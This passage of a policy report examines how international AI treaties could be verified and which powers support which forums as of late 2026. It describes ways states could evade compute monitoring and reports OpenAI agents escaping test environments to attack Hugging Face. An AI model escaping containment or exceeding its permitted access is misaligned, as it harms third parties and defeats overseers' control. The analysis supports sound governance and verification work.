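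The difference between 1,000 and 10,000 chips matters a great deal when the compute limit is low. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would reach the draft superintelligence treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A government could therefore break the limit with a facility that satellites would probably miss. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines underwater sites, which would be even harder to see, though it is unclear whether anyone could build them large enough for frontier training.

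Counting chips as they leave the factory is more promising. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory those processors need. If every new chip went into a monitored building, inspectors would only have to find chips made before the agreement, which is still a big job. Of the 20.2 million frontier chips in one count, researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million might stay unaccounted for after further work.

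**Training records.** A developer could save snapshots of a model throughout training and log the data used between them. Inspectors could then rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training and check whether the results match. They would need computers that both sides trust, and nobody has yet shown that the method works against a state that forges its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a cluster as raw evidence for such checks.

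Company logs are a simpler starting point. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each developer to record how many chip-hours go to research, to customers and to other work. They concede that basic logs can't verify a slowdown because they are too easy to manipulate, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be enough to catch a company that doubled its research, but not one that broke the rules slightly.

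**Model evaluation.** Inspectors can already test a model for dangerous abilities if a developer gives them access. But they can't yet confirm, without trusting the developer, that the tested model is the one the developer runs. Baker and colleagues add that a model could pass every agreed test and still be dangerous, because a technical rule may not capture the risk that governments care about.

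**Whistleblowers and interviews.** Frontier training involves many people, any of whom could report a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that governments have used whistleblowers and interviews before and would need no technical advances to use them again. These methods would therefore be essential in any agreement signed soon. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how afraid they are to report it. An engineer in a military laboratory, who may face prison for speaking out, is less likely to come forward than an engineer at a Californian company, who can call a journalist.

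The monitoring methods that are ready now are generally the easiest for a determined state to evade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. For example, chips that reliably count their own operations would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic is 95 per cent accurate when the data centre cooperates, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

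Ansari argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, provided tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The IAEA's seals work the same way. This is a sensible standard for a treaty, but it helps only if somebody acts on the evidence.

### Why weapons software is harder to check

Large training runs are easier to monitor than autonomous drones because they need thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and months of work. An autonomous drone needs a small processor that is hard to tell from the one in a human-piloted drone. An army could demonstrate software that waits for an operator's approval, then install a different version the night before an attack. Inspectors would have to read the software and then make sure that nobody changed it, and few armed forces would let a rival do either.

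*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Software emits no comparable signal for inspectors to measure. One of the few physical clues that a weapon is autonomous is the lack of a communications link, which means that no human can intervene after launch, but a weapon with a link may still choose its own targets.

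Checks after an attack are more realistic. A treaty could require armed forces to record who approved each strike, and investigators could examine wreckage. They could use this evidence to check some of the limits governments have discussed, such as a maximum search time or area, more easily than a general duty of human control. But the army under suspicion would still hold most of the records, so a ban on autonomous weapons would rely more on soldiers' training, domestic courts and public shame than a cap on training frontier AI models would.

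The same difficulty applies to AI in nuclear command. No government will let foreigners inspect the system that launches its missiles, so a promise to keep humans in control of it is nearly impossible to verify.

### How compute limits age

Even perfect inspection of a compute limit becomes less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year by placing models and tests from different years on a single scale.

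At that rate, developers could train a model after one year that originally needed six times the compute allowed under a fixed limit, and after two years one that needed 36 times as much. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would by then allow a model that originally needed 3.6 × 10²⁵. To hold capabilities steady, governments would have to divide the limit by six every year. After three years it would be about 4.6 × 10²¹, below the level at which the draft superintelligence treaty starts to require monitoring.

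Falling limits also make prohibited training runs easier to hide. A run that once needed 10,000 chips for a month would need about 280 after two years, so a site that satellites can usually find could be replaced by one that fits in a few containers. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden sites to fail first, well before the tracking of new chips.

The estimate is uncertain, and progress might slow if an agreement worked, because much of that progress comes from experiments on large clusters, which a limit would restrict. But Ansari describes further loopholes. A developer could secretly train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays under the limit. Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model think for longer, which uses no training compute.

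In a recent example of how quickly the numbers change, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used no more than 10²⁶ operations. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that the most powerful Claude models may have used more. Even so, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of nearly that size.

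Governments could limit something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns of drawbacks. Loss would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations does not capture. However, it does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss alone would leave that stage unrestricted. Inspectors would also need access to the model itself.

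Another answer is to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions. Monitoring would have to be much more intrusive, because a few researchers are harder to monitor than a data center. A treaty body that can lower the limits quickly, like the one in the draft superintelligence treaty, seems more practical.

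### What each option could supply

Chips and data centres are equally visible whether a treaty is negotiated at the UN or in a private meeting of twenty governments. The choice of legal route mainly affects who may inspect them, who votes on the findings, and who can block a penalty.

A CCW protocol would probably have weak verification, like the convention itself. The amended protocol on mines, for instance, requires annual reports and criminal penalties for individuals but provides no inspectors. Negotiators could add inspectors for autonomous weapons, though any party could object.

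The General Assembly lacks binding power, but it can ask for investigations. In 1987 it asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use, and UN inspectors acting under that request confirmed the use of sarin in Syria in 2013. A similar team could examine serious AI incidents, though it would need permission to enter the country, as the inspectors in Syria did.

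The Security Council has the strongest powers, but they are also the least reliable. In 1991 it created a commission that inspected Iraq's weapons sites and put remote-controlled cameras in some of them. But in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, showing that a veto can end the collection of information as well as block a response. Under Resolution 1540, the Council checks states' laws but not their conduct. A state that thinks the Council has wronged it has no regular court to appeal to.

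A standalone treaty can include all four steps because negotiators write it from scratch. It could combine the OPCW's right of challenge inspection with a version of snapback, under which an agreed penalty takes effect unless members vote to stop it. The most credible penalty may be a supply cutoff, in which members that make AI chips and chipmaking machines refuse to supply a violator, much as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade with countries outside it. That threat would work against most countries, but much less well against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, or against China as it builds its own.

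For those two, the main penalty for a violation would be the end of the agreement. The law of treaties lets the other parties suspend a treaty after a serious breach, and each side would know that the other could resume the race. That threat may be enough to deter violations as long as both fear the race more than they hope to win it.

The table shows the usual arrangement for each option, or the most that its members could realistically add.

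| Option | Collecting information | Judging a breach | Responding | Settling disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | National reports; inspectors only if no party objects | Meetings of the parties, by consensus | Prosecution at home; publicity | Consultation |
| General Assembly norm | Reports on request; investigators where the host allows them | Resolution, by vote | Criticism and recommended measures | Advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice |
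| Security Council decision | Inspectors or expert panels, unless a permanent member vetoes them | The Council, subject to veto | Sanctions or force, subject to veto | No regular appeal |
| Standalone treaty in the UN | Up to regular and challenge inspections | The treaty's own council or conference | Loss of rights, trade limits, report to the Security Council | Arbitration or a court, if the text provides for it |
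| Standalone treaty outside the UN | The same, with chip tracking by the main producers | A council that the founders design | Cutting off chips; suspending the treaty | Whatever the members choose |
| Political declaration | Voluntary reports, journalists and whistleblowers | Each government for itself | Publicity | Informal talks |

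## What the major powers have said and how far they would go

These enforcement systems can work only if the governments with the most advanced AI accept them. Several of those governments stated their positions at the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. A speech commits a government to very little, though, so its votes, signatures and ratifications are better evidence of how far it would go.

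### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. Borenstein and Peltz quote him as saying in the same speech that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. He offered America's allies and partners a share in the benefits.

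Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, had explained the administration's reasons more fully at a summit in Washington on 25 June. He said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He criticised countries that want to control every layer of the technology within their own borders. He wanted countries instead to pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, through partnerships among free-market economies. President Donald Trump gave a more strategic reason on 22 September, when he said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology while it was trying to win the race with China.

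Helberg's reason is an argument against heavy regulation from any source, including Congress. Trump objects to limits that apply only to Americans, so his reason would not rule out a limit that bound China equally and that both countries could verify. Neither reason explains very well why the United States voted in February 2026 against the members of a scientific panel that can only write reports. A better explanation is probably Kratsios's worry about where modest UN bodies might lead, which he expressed with the word "drift".

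Trump sounded more open to safety measures in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

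These remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means voluntary promises by companies, the approach his administration has taken at home. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the term covers far more than the superintelligence that some draft treaties would ban. On 3 December the White House said six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

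Auditors with access to six leading American companies could see more than any UN body can now. But foreign governments would have to take the American government's word for what the auditors found, and a company could drop its promise without breaking a treaty. The accord could still help a later agreement, because it would give companies practice in being inspected.

Since 2025, American votes on AI have mostly matched American speeches. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since the United States says humans will control their use but voted against the Assembly resolution that demanded human control. The larger inconsistency is between administrations. Under President Joe Biden, the United States led the Assembly's first AI resolution and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, both in 2024. Governments that negotiate with the United States therefore have to consider whether the next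 president will keep the agreement.

### China

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, took nearly the opposite position at the September meeting. He said China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI and wants an early global framework based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. He called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also said exclusive "small circles" in technology split technical standards and force countries to take sides. He doesn't appear to have named a country, but the description fits partnerships like the one Helberg was promoting.

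On safety, he made fairly general requests for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for firm action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. On military AI, he asked states to be cautious, avoid arms races and miscalculation, and keep the final decision with humans.

China's position on the UN has been consistent for some time. When the Global Dialogue was launched in September 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025) praised the resolution that created the dialogue and the scientific panel as "a significant step forward". According to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), Ma also wanted all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and an equal say in decisions, and he opposed using AI to maintain hegemony. In April 2026, Chinese ambassador Li Song repeated the "main channel" position at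 an event on energy in Vienna (Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026)).

The Chinese government's most detailed statement is its Global AI Governance Action Plan of 26 July 2025. Most of the plan's thirteen points are about development, such as digital infrastructure, data, open-source cooperation and training for poorer countries. It also calls for risk assessments, shared information about threats and common technical standards, and it backs the UN's panel and Dialogue. It includes no inspections or penalties.

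Reuters described the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces. That describes their speeches fairly, but it makes China sound more willing to accept limits than the evidence shows. A UN-centred system would constrain China little, because the Assembly cannot bind it, China can veto Council decisions, and a framework based on "broad consensus" would be hard to finish if China objected. Fu's speech, as Xinhua reported it, proposed nothing that would require a Chinese developer to stop a training run or admit a foreign inspector.

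China's position on autonomous weapons shows how much can depend on a definition. In April 2018 it told the CCW talks that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. But a position paper it submitted that month gave such weapons five features:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes at any point while they carry out their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
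- They kill regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and may develop beyond what humans expect.

In 2022, China used the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called even a highly autonomous weapon "acceptable" if humans could suspend it at any time.

A drone that searches a district for hours and picks its own targets would be acceptable under the Chinese definition if its operator could call it back. Most supporters of a treaty want to restrict this kind of weapon. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, since it might attack their own soldiers and they could not switch it off. China could easily accept a ban on such weapons, and the ban would change very little.

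China has also been more cautious in its votes than in its speeches. It abstained on the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and it did not vote for the resolution on human control of nuclear command, despite Fu's statement about the final decision. It has also declined to endorse the last two summit declarations on military AI.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

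China has also created an AI body outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, the same day China published its action plan. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented it as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide.

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, less than a year after the proposal. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. A council makes the decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The council can also admit observers and set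 up working groups.

According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, WAICO's three priorities are to build AI capacity in developing countries, match countries that need technology with those that supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. None of these limits what AI members may build or how their armies may use it, so WAICO is not yet a source of peace norms in any strong sense.

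Eight more countries had joined by August 2026, bringing the total to 37. SESEC's list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but not India, the United Kingdom, the United States or any EU country. The members have about 40 per cent of the world's people, and over two-fifths of those live in China. A Chinese estimate that the members cover nearly half of the world's population and territory is somewhat generous.

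China was the first member to ratify the agreement creating WAICO, Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The other members had yet to finish approving the agreement, so the number of signatures probably overstates how established WAICO was.

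China calls the UN the main channel but has founded its own organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai. It says the two complement each other, and Secretary-General António Guterres gave this some support. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But he then said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, which could apply to WAICO too.

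A government can belong to WAICO and still want stronger rules elsewhere. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa, both members, signed the September call for a new institution on frontier AI. Brazil joined WAICO and has also helped lead the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. These countries may simply want access to Chinese technology and training, in which case their membership is weak evidence of their views on safety.

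WAICO could become more relevant to safety if China used it to test a common system for reporting incidents. Its members include China, one of the two countries with the leading developers, while neither country has signed the Paris Call. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed on something much narrower two days after the Council meeting. Before Xi's visit to Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave Super Intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi sounded different at the White House, where he said the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control".

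The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) describes the White House fact sheet of 25 September. The United States and China established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House noted that the leaders had agreed to say SI instead of AI.

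Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry published a one-page statement with few details. The statement, too, announced a way of communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue in November. The countries would also sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. The two texts agree on the main points. Both reports date from September, so they cannot show whether the planned November dialogue took place.

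According to reports, neither government defined "incident." The definition matters because each would be reporting mostly on its own companies. Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. A quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack, but only if the company has told Washington and Washington thinks the break-in is serious enough to report. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken of a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. A duty to notify would be stronger than a channel that either side may use when it likes.

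A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They did not need to trust each other or disarm first, because neither wanted a war over a misunderstanding. The same interest exists for AI, though an escaped agent is much harder to identify than a nuclear explosion.

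The record between Washington and Beijing is worse. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. It also refused a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A channel is least reliable when one side thinks it can punish the other by refusing to talk. The two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement.

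Still, the September agreement is important evidence of what is possible. The Trump administration rejected global governance on Wednesday and agreed to an AI channel with its main rival on Friday. It could do both because the channel creates no organisation, gives no third country a vote and leaves each side in control of what it reveals. The same features limit such a deal. It restrains nobody, and other countries learn about an incident only if Washington or Beijing tells them.

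Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to keep relations between the two countries stable. If those contacts produce a shared definition of an AI incident, other governments could adopt it in a wider agreement. The Center on International Cooperation similarly thinks narrow deals and coalitions might eventually come together in the UN's universal processes.

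### Russia

Russia wants each government to control AI in its own country. At the September Council meeting, its deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, said the first step in reducing risk was to ensure that humans control what AI does, and that each state should set those controls itself. He also said that international dialogue must be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. Under those terms, companies and campaigners would be observers at most, and no state would have to accept a rule it disliked.

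Russia has not applied the consensus principle very consistently. It used consensus to block a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva, then days later put its own AI text to a vote in New York, where it passed despite the objections of 57 states. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the text's supporters wanted a digital future free from the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations, according to Коммерсантъ. The New York text was non-binding, while the Geneva mandate might have led to a treaty, but Lepkin's call for consensus had not been limited to treaties.

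Russia's attitude to binding law also varies by subject. It wants the UN's new forum on cyberspace to discuss binding agreements but says existing law is enough for autonomous weapons. The war in Ukraine probably explains much of this, because a treaty could restrict weapons that Russia is already using or wants to use. Borenstein and Peltz quote Kentaro Toyama, a professor at the University of Michigan, who said that a Russian drone seemingly using AI had selected a target by itself in August 2026 and killed three Ukrainians.

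Russia also signed the WAICO agreement, which suggests that it doesn't object to new organisations as such. It is comfortable with bodies that share technology and talk about sovereignty, but it has given little sign that it would accept inspections or limits on its armed forces.

### The European Union and France

EU governments are the most consistent supporters of international rules for civilian AI. They already have binding rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024, so global standards would impose fewer new duties on their companies than on most others, and could protect those companies from less regulated competitors. This self-interest makes the EU's support more credible, since it has already accepted some of what it asks of others.

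France has tried hardest to bring frontier AI into the Security Council. Along with Denmark and Greece, it supported a joint statement on AI and security that Slovenia initiated on 31 December 2025 (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*). In September 2026 its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI with atomic energy and said the world must regulate it to use its potential and "avoid the worst". A month later, he wrote in *Le Grand Continent* that the effort to regulate AI internationally was irreversible (Puel). No other permanent member of the Council has gone this far, though France has not proposed a binding resolution.

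The EU nevertheless voted against the Russian text on AI governance in November 2026. Ireland, speaking for the bloc, objected on procedural grounds, saying the text came ahead of discussions the UN had already planned. The vote is consistent with wanting international rules but not wanting one country to write them early.

The EU may have had other reasons that Ireland did not give. The text supported "digital sovereignty", which some European governments associate with censorship, and its sponsors included Belarus and North Korea. Few EU members wanted to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war in Ukraine. But the EU could have abstained and explained its objections, as more than forty states did in some form. Its no vote made it easier for Chumakov to tell developing countries that the West was putting off important decisions.

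European support is weaker on military AI. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. France wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but several eastern members have recently left the landmine treaty and might be wary of another ban.

France has shown a similar reluctance on nuclear weapons. In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise covers much more than the final decision and comes close to what the Assembly demanded three years later, yet all three countries voted against the Assembly's text.

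### The United Kingdom

The British government accepts that AI companies cannot manage the risks alone. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council in September 2026 that the companies' leaders were saying so, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He said governments must make sure that AI is safe, companies are open about it and countries are better prepared for accidents.

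Miliband's main proposal was to put AI at the centre of the G20, the group of large economies that the United Kingdom will chair in 2027. He wants a single set of global standards for safe development. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, so the countries that matter most could negotiate in a much smaller group than the Assembly. But the G20 works by consensus, so American opposition could stop the plan. Its declarations are not binding, and most developing countries would have no seat of their own.

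Britain's record is less consistent than Miliband's speech suggests. The United Kingdom hosted the first global summit on AI safety in 2023, but in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign a Paris summit's declaration. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. In November 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which was more specific about safety.

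The United Kingdom voted for the Assembly's 2023 resolution on the urgent need to address the challenges that autonomous weapons raise. In Geneva, however, it maintains that existing law is enough. It seems willing to support almost any international work on AI that does not place new legal limits on its armed forces.

### India

India wants a bigger role in writing the rules for civilian AI. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, where he called for a collective global effort on governance and standards, and for the Global South to have access to AI. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Both summits brought governments and companies together outside the UN, and India could shape their agendas more easily than the General Assembly's.

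India's position on weapons is closer to that of the great powers than to that of the developing countries it often speaks for. It has argued in the CCW talks that a binding treaty on autonomous weapons would be premature. In December 2023 it was one of only four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, because it did not want a second process alongside the CCW. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and refuses to join either the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the landmine treaty.

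India would probably also resist a general law on AI from the Security Council. It objected in 2004 when the Council legislated on weapons of mass destruction, and it still has no permanent seat. India had not joined WAICO by August 2026, and it may see little reason to join an organisation led by China, its main Asian rival.

### The Group of 77

The Group of 77 is a bloc of developing countries at the UN. It now has 134 members, including India, and negotiates jointly with China. It deals with economic questions, so its priorities for AI are access to technology, money, training and a real part in decisions. The Non-Aligned Movement, which has many of the same members, usually speaks on disarmament and has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

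These countries have practical reasons to prefer the UN. Each has a vote in the Assembly, and most were never invited to the smaller meetings where richer countries write declarations. They have much less influence in the Security Council. When the Council first debated climate change in 2007, Pakistan complained on the group's behalf that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. The group could make the same complaint about an order on AI, especially one that affected development.

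Members of the Group of 77 agree that poorer countries should get more from AI, but they don't all want Russia or China to lead the effort. The Russian text received 79 votes, so even if all of them came from the group, at least 55 members did not support it. About a hundred members had not joined WAICO by August 2026.

A promise of AI technology might persuade many states to accept safety rules, as the promise of peaceful nuclear technology did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the states with the most to offer disagree about the terms. China promises cooperation through WAICO, while the United States offers partnerships with free-market economies. As described so far, neither offer requires states to accept inspections or limits on AI.

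### Where each power stands

The table below gives each power's position in early December 2026 or, if it has not spoken recently, its last clear position. India's position on weapons is the oldest. The protocol column covers autonomous weapons, and the Assembly column covers civilian AI. "Conditional" means a power has accepted some versions of the option and refused others, or has attached conditions that would exclude many versions. France and the EU share a row, although only France has a vote in the Security Council. A dash means the Group of 77 does not act as a bloc on the option.

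| Power | CCW protocol | General Assembly norms | Binding Security Council decision | Standalone treaty | Political declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Conditional |
| China | Conditional | Supports | No clear statement | Supports for cooperation | Conditional |
| Russia | Opposes | Conditional | Opposes | Conditional | Conditional |
| EU and France | Supports | Supports | Conditional | Conditional | Supports |
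| United Kingdom | Opposes | Supports | No clear statement | Conditional | Supports |
| India | Opposes | Supports | Opposes | Opposes for weapons | Conditional |
| Group of 77 | – | Supports | – | – | – |

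## The arguments for and against placing the norms in the UN

Governments and researchers mostly make four arguments about the choice of forum. Supporters of the UN argue that only the UN can make rules for everybody, and that many separate forums let states pick the weakest. Supporters of a separate agreement argue that a few capable states can agree on more by themselves. The fourth argument, that using an existing body saves money and time, can favour either the UN or an older treaty such as the CCW.

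### Universality

This argument has four premises:

1. AI risks cross borders, so rules that cover only some countries leave gaps.
2. Only the UN includes nearly every state.
3. States see rules as more legitimate if they helped to write them.
4. States keep rules better if they see them as legitimate.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), argues that AI rules must be global to work. Otherwise, countries may compete to have the loosest rules, and nobody can trace an incident across several jurisdictions. Chesterman, who was the group's principal researcher, writes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that this may be the strongest reason to involve more countries.

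However, a gap in coverage matters only if somebody can use it. A country without large data centres cannot shelter a frontier developer, so leaving it out of a training cap does little harm today. But developers can build data centres in new places, and would have a reason to if a cap covered only some countries. Gaps also matter much more for misuse than for training, because a criminal can run a downloaded model almost anywhere.

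**Membership.** The advisory body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park safety summit. It found that 118 countries had taken part in none of them. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group for Western Europe and its partners.

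Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven, which was inevitable because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers. The body left out UN texts, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that every member of UNESCO adopted in 2021. The count is therefore good evidence of which countries are missing when governments meet outside the UN, but not of how much influence those countries would have inside it.

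Every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly, but 72 did not vote when it appointed its scientific panel on AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI. A single UN forum might help more states take part. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out that scattered institutions make poorer countries spread their money and diplomats across many meetings.

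A bigger problem is that the UN's members are states, while companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI. Chesterman notes that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to making their own digital laws consistent with international law but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. Governments can still turn a UN norm into national law, and American export controls on chips show how much power a state can have over the industry. But only a few governments have that power, and they can use it with or without the UN.

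**Legitimacy.** The third premise is plausible. India, for example, objected in 2004 when the Security Council made general law without it. The fourth premise has much less support. In a survey of Chicago residents published in 1990, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people obeyed the law more when they thought the authorities were fair, but states may behave differently. The Soviet Union, for example, helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it on an enormous scale.

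Supporters can reply that legitimacy matters most where a rule depends on voluntary help. A government that had no say in a chip-tracking scheme could inspect warehouses slowly or lose paperwork without openly breaking the rules. This is a reasonable argument for including countries that make, trade or host chips, but a weaker one for expecting the United States or China to obey a rule because 190 other countries approved it.

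### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

The advisory body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international AI agency, but it chose not to. It thought that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year. Its seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

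Chesterman writes more bluntly that there was no appetite "and even less money" for anything ambitious at that year's UN summit. So the people who made the fullest case for global rules proposed institutions without the power to enforce them.

They did describe what might change their minds: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, signs of superintelligence, or the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. They also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge.

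Events have come closer to the first threshold than to the second. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from their test environments, but investigators could trace them to OpenAI. This makes the case for an agency stronger than it was in 2024. Support for creating one may be no greater, however, since the United States now opposes even the UN's scientific panel.

### The small group

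The main argument for starting outside the UN has three premises:

1. Few states can build frontier AI.
2. A few parties agree faster, and on more, than many do.
3. Other states can join later.

Of the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives, nine were among the top 60 AI nations, according to draft slides on the advisory body's work published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The other 51 of the top 60 had therefore joined at least one initiative, which suggests that smaller forums already reach most of the countries with substantial AI industries.

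The premise that only a few countries have the relevant capability is true of frontier training but false of autonomous weapons, which many countries can build. It may also become less true of training. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls each year to about a sixth of the previous year's amount, as Ho and colleagues estimated, today's frontier will soon be within reach of many more countries. Supporters of a small group can answer that the newest models will be the most dangerous, and that only a few countries will have them at any given time.

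**Speed.** Agreement might take longer when more governments have to accept a draft. Suppose each government has a 99 per cent chance of accepting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them accept is then 98 per cent for two governments (0.99²), 28 per cent for the CCW's 128 parties and 14 per cent for the UN's 193 members.

These figures are only illustrative, since real governments influence one another, but they show that the consensus rule is the obstacle. The same draft would almost certainly pass among 193 states if it needed only a two-thirds vote. The treaty banning nuclear weapons passed quickly because negotiators could vote.

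Cihon and colleagues cite figures from trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months, but they agreed on a deeper cut of 38 per cent and also made new rules on services and intellectual property. The comparison supports the claim that small groups are faster, but counts against the claim that they agree on more.

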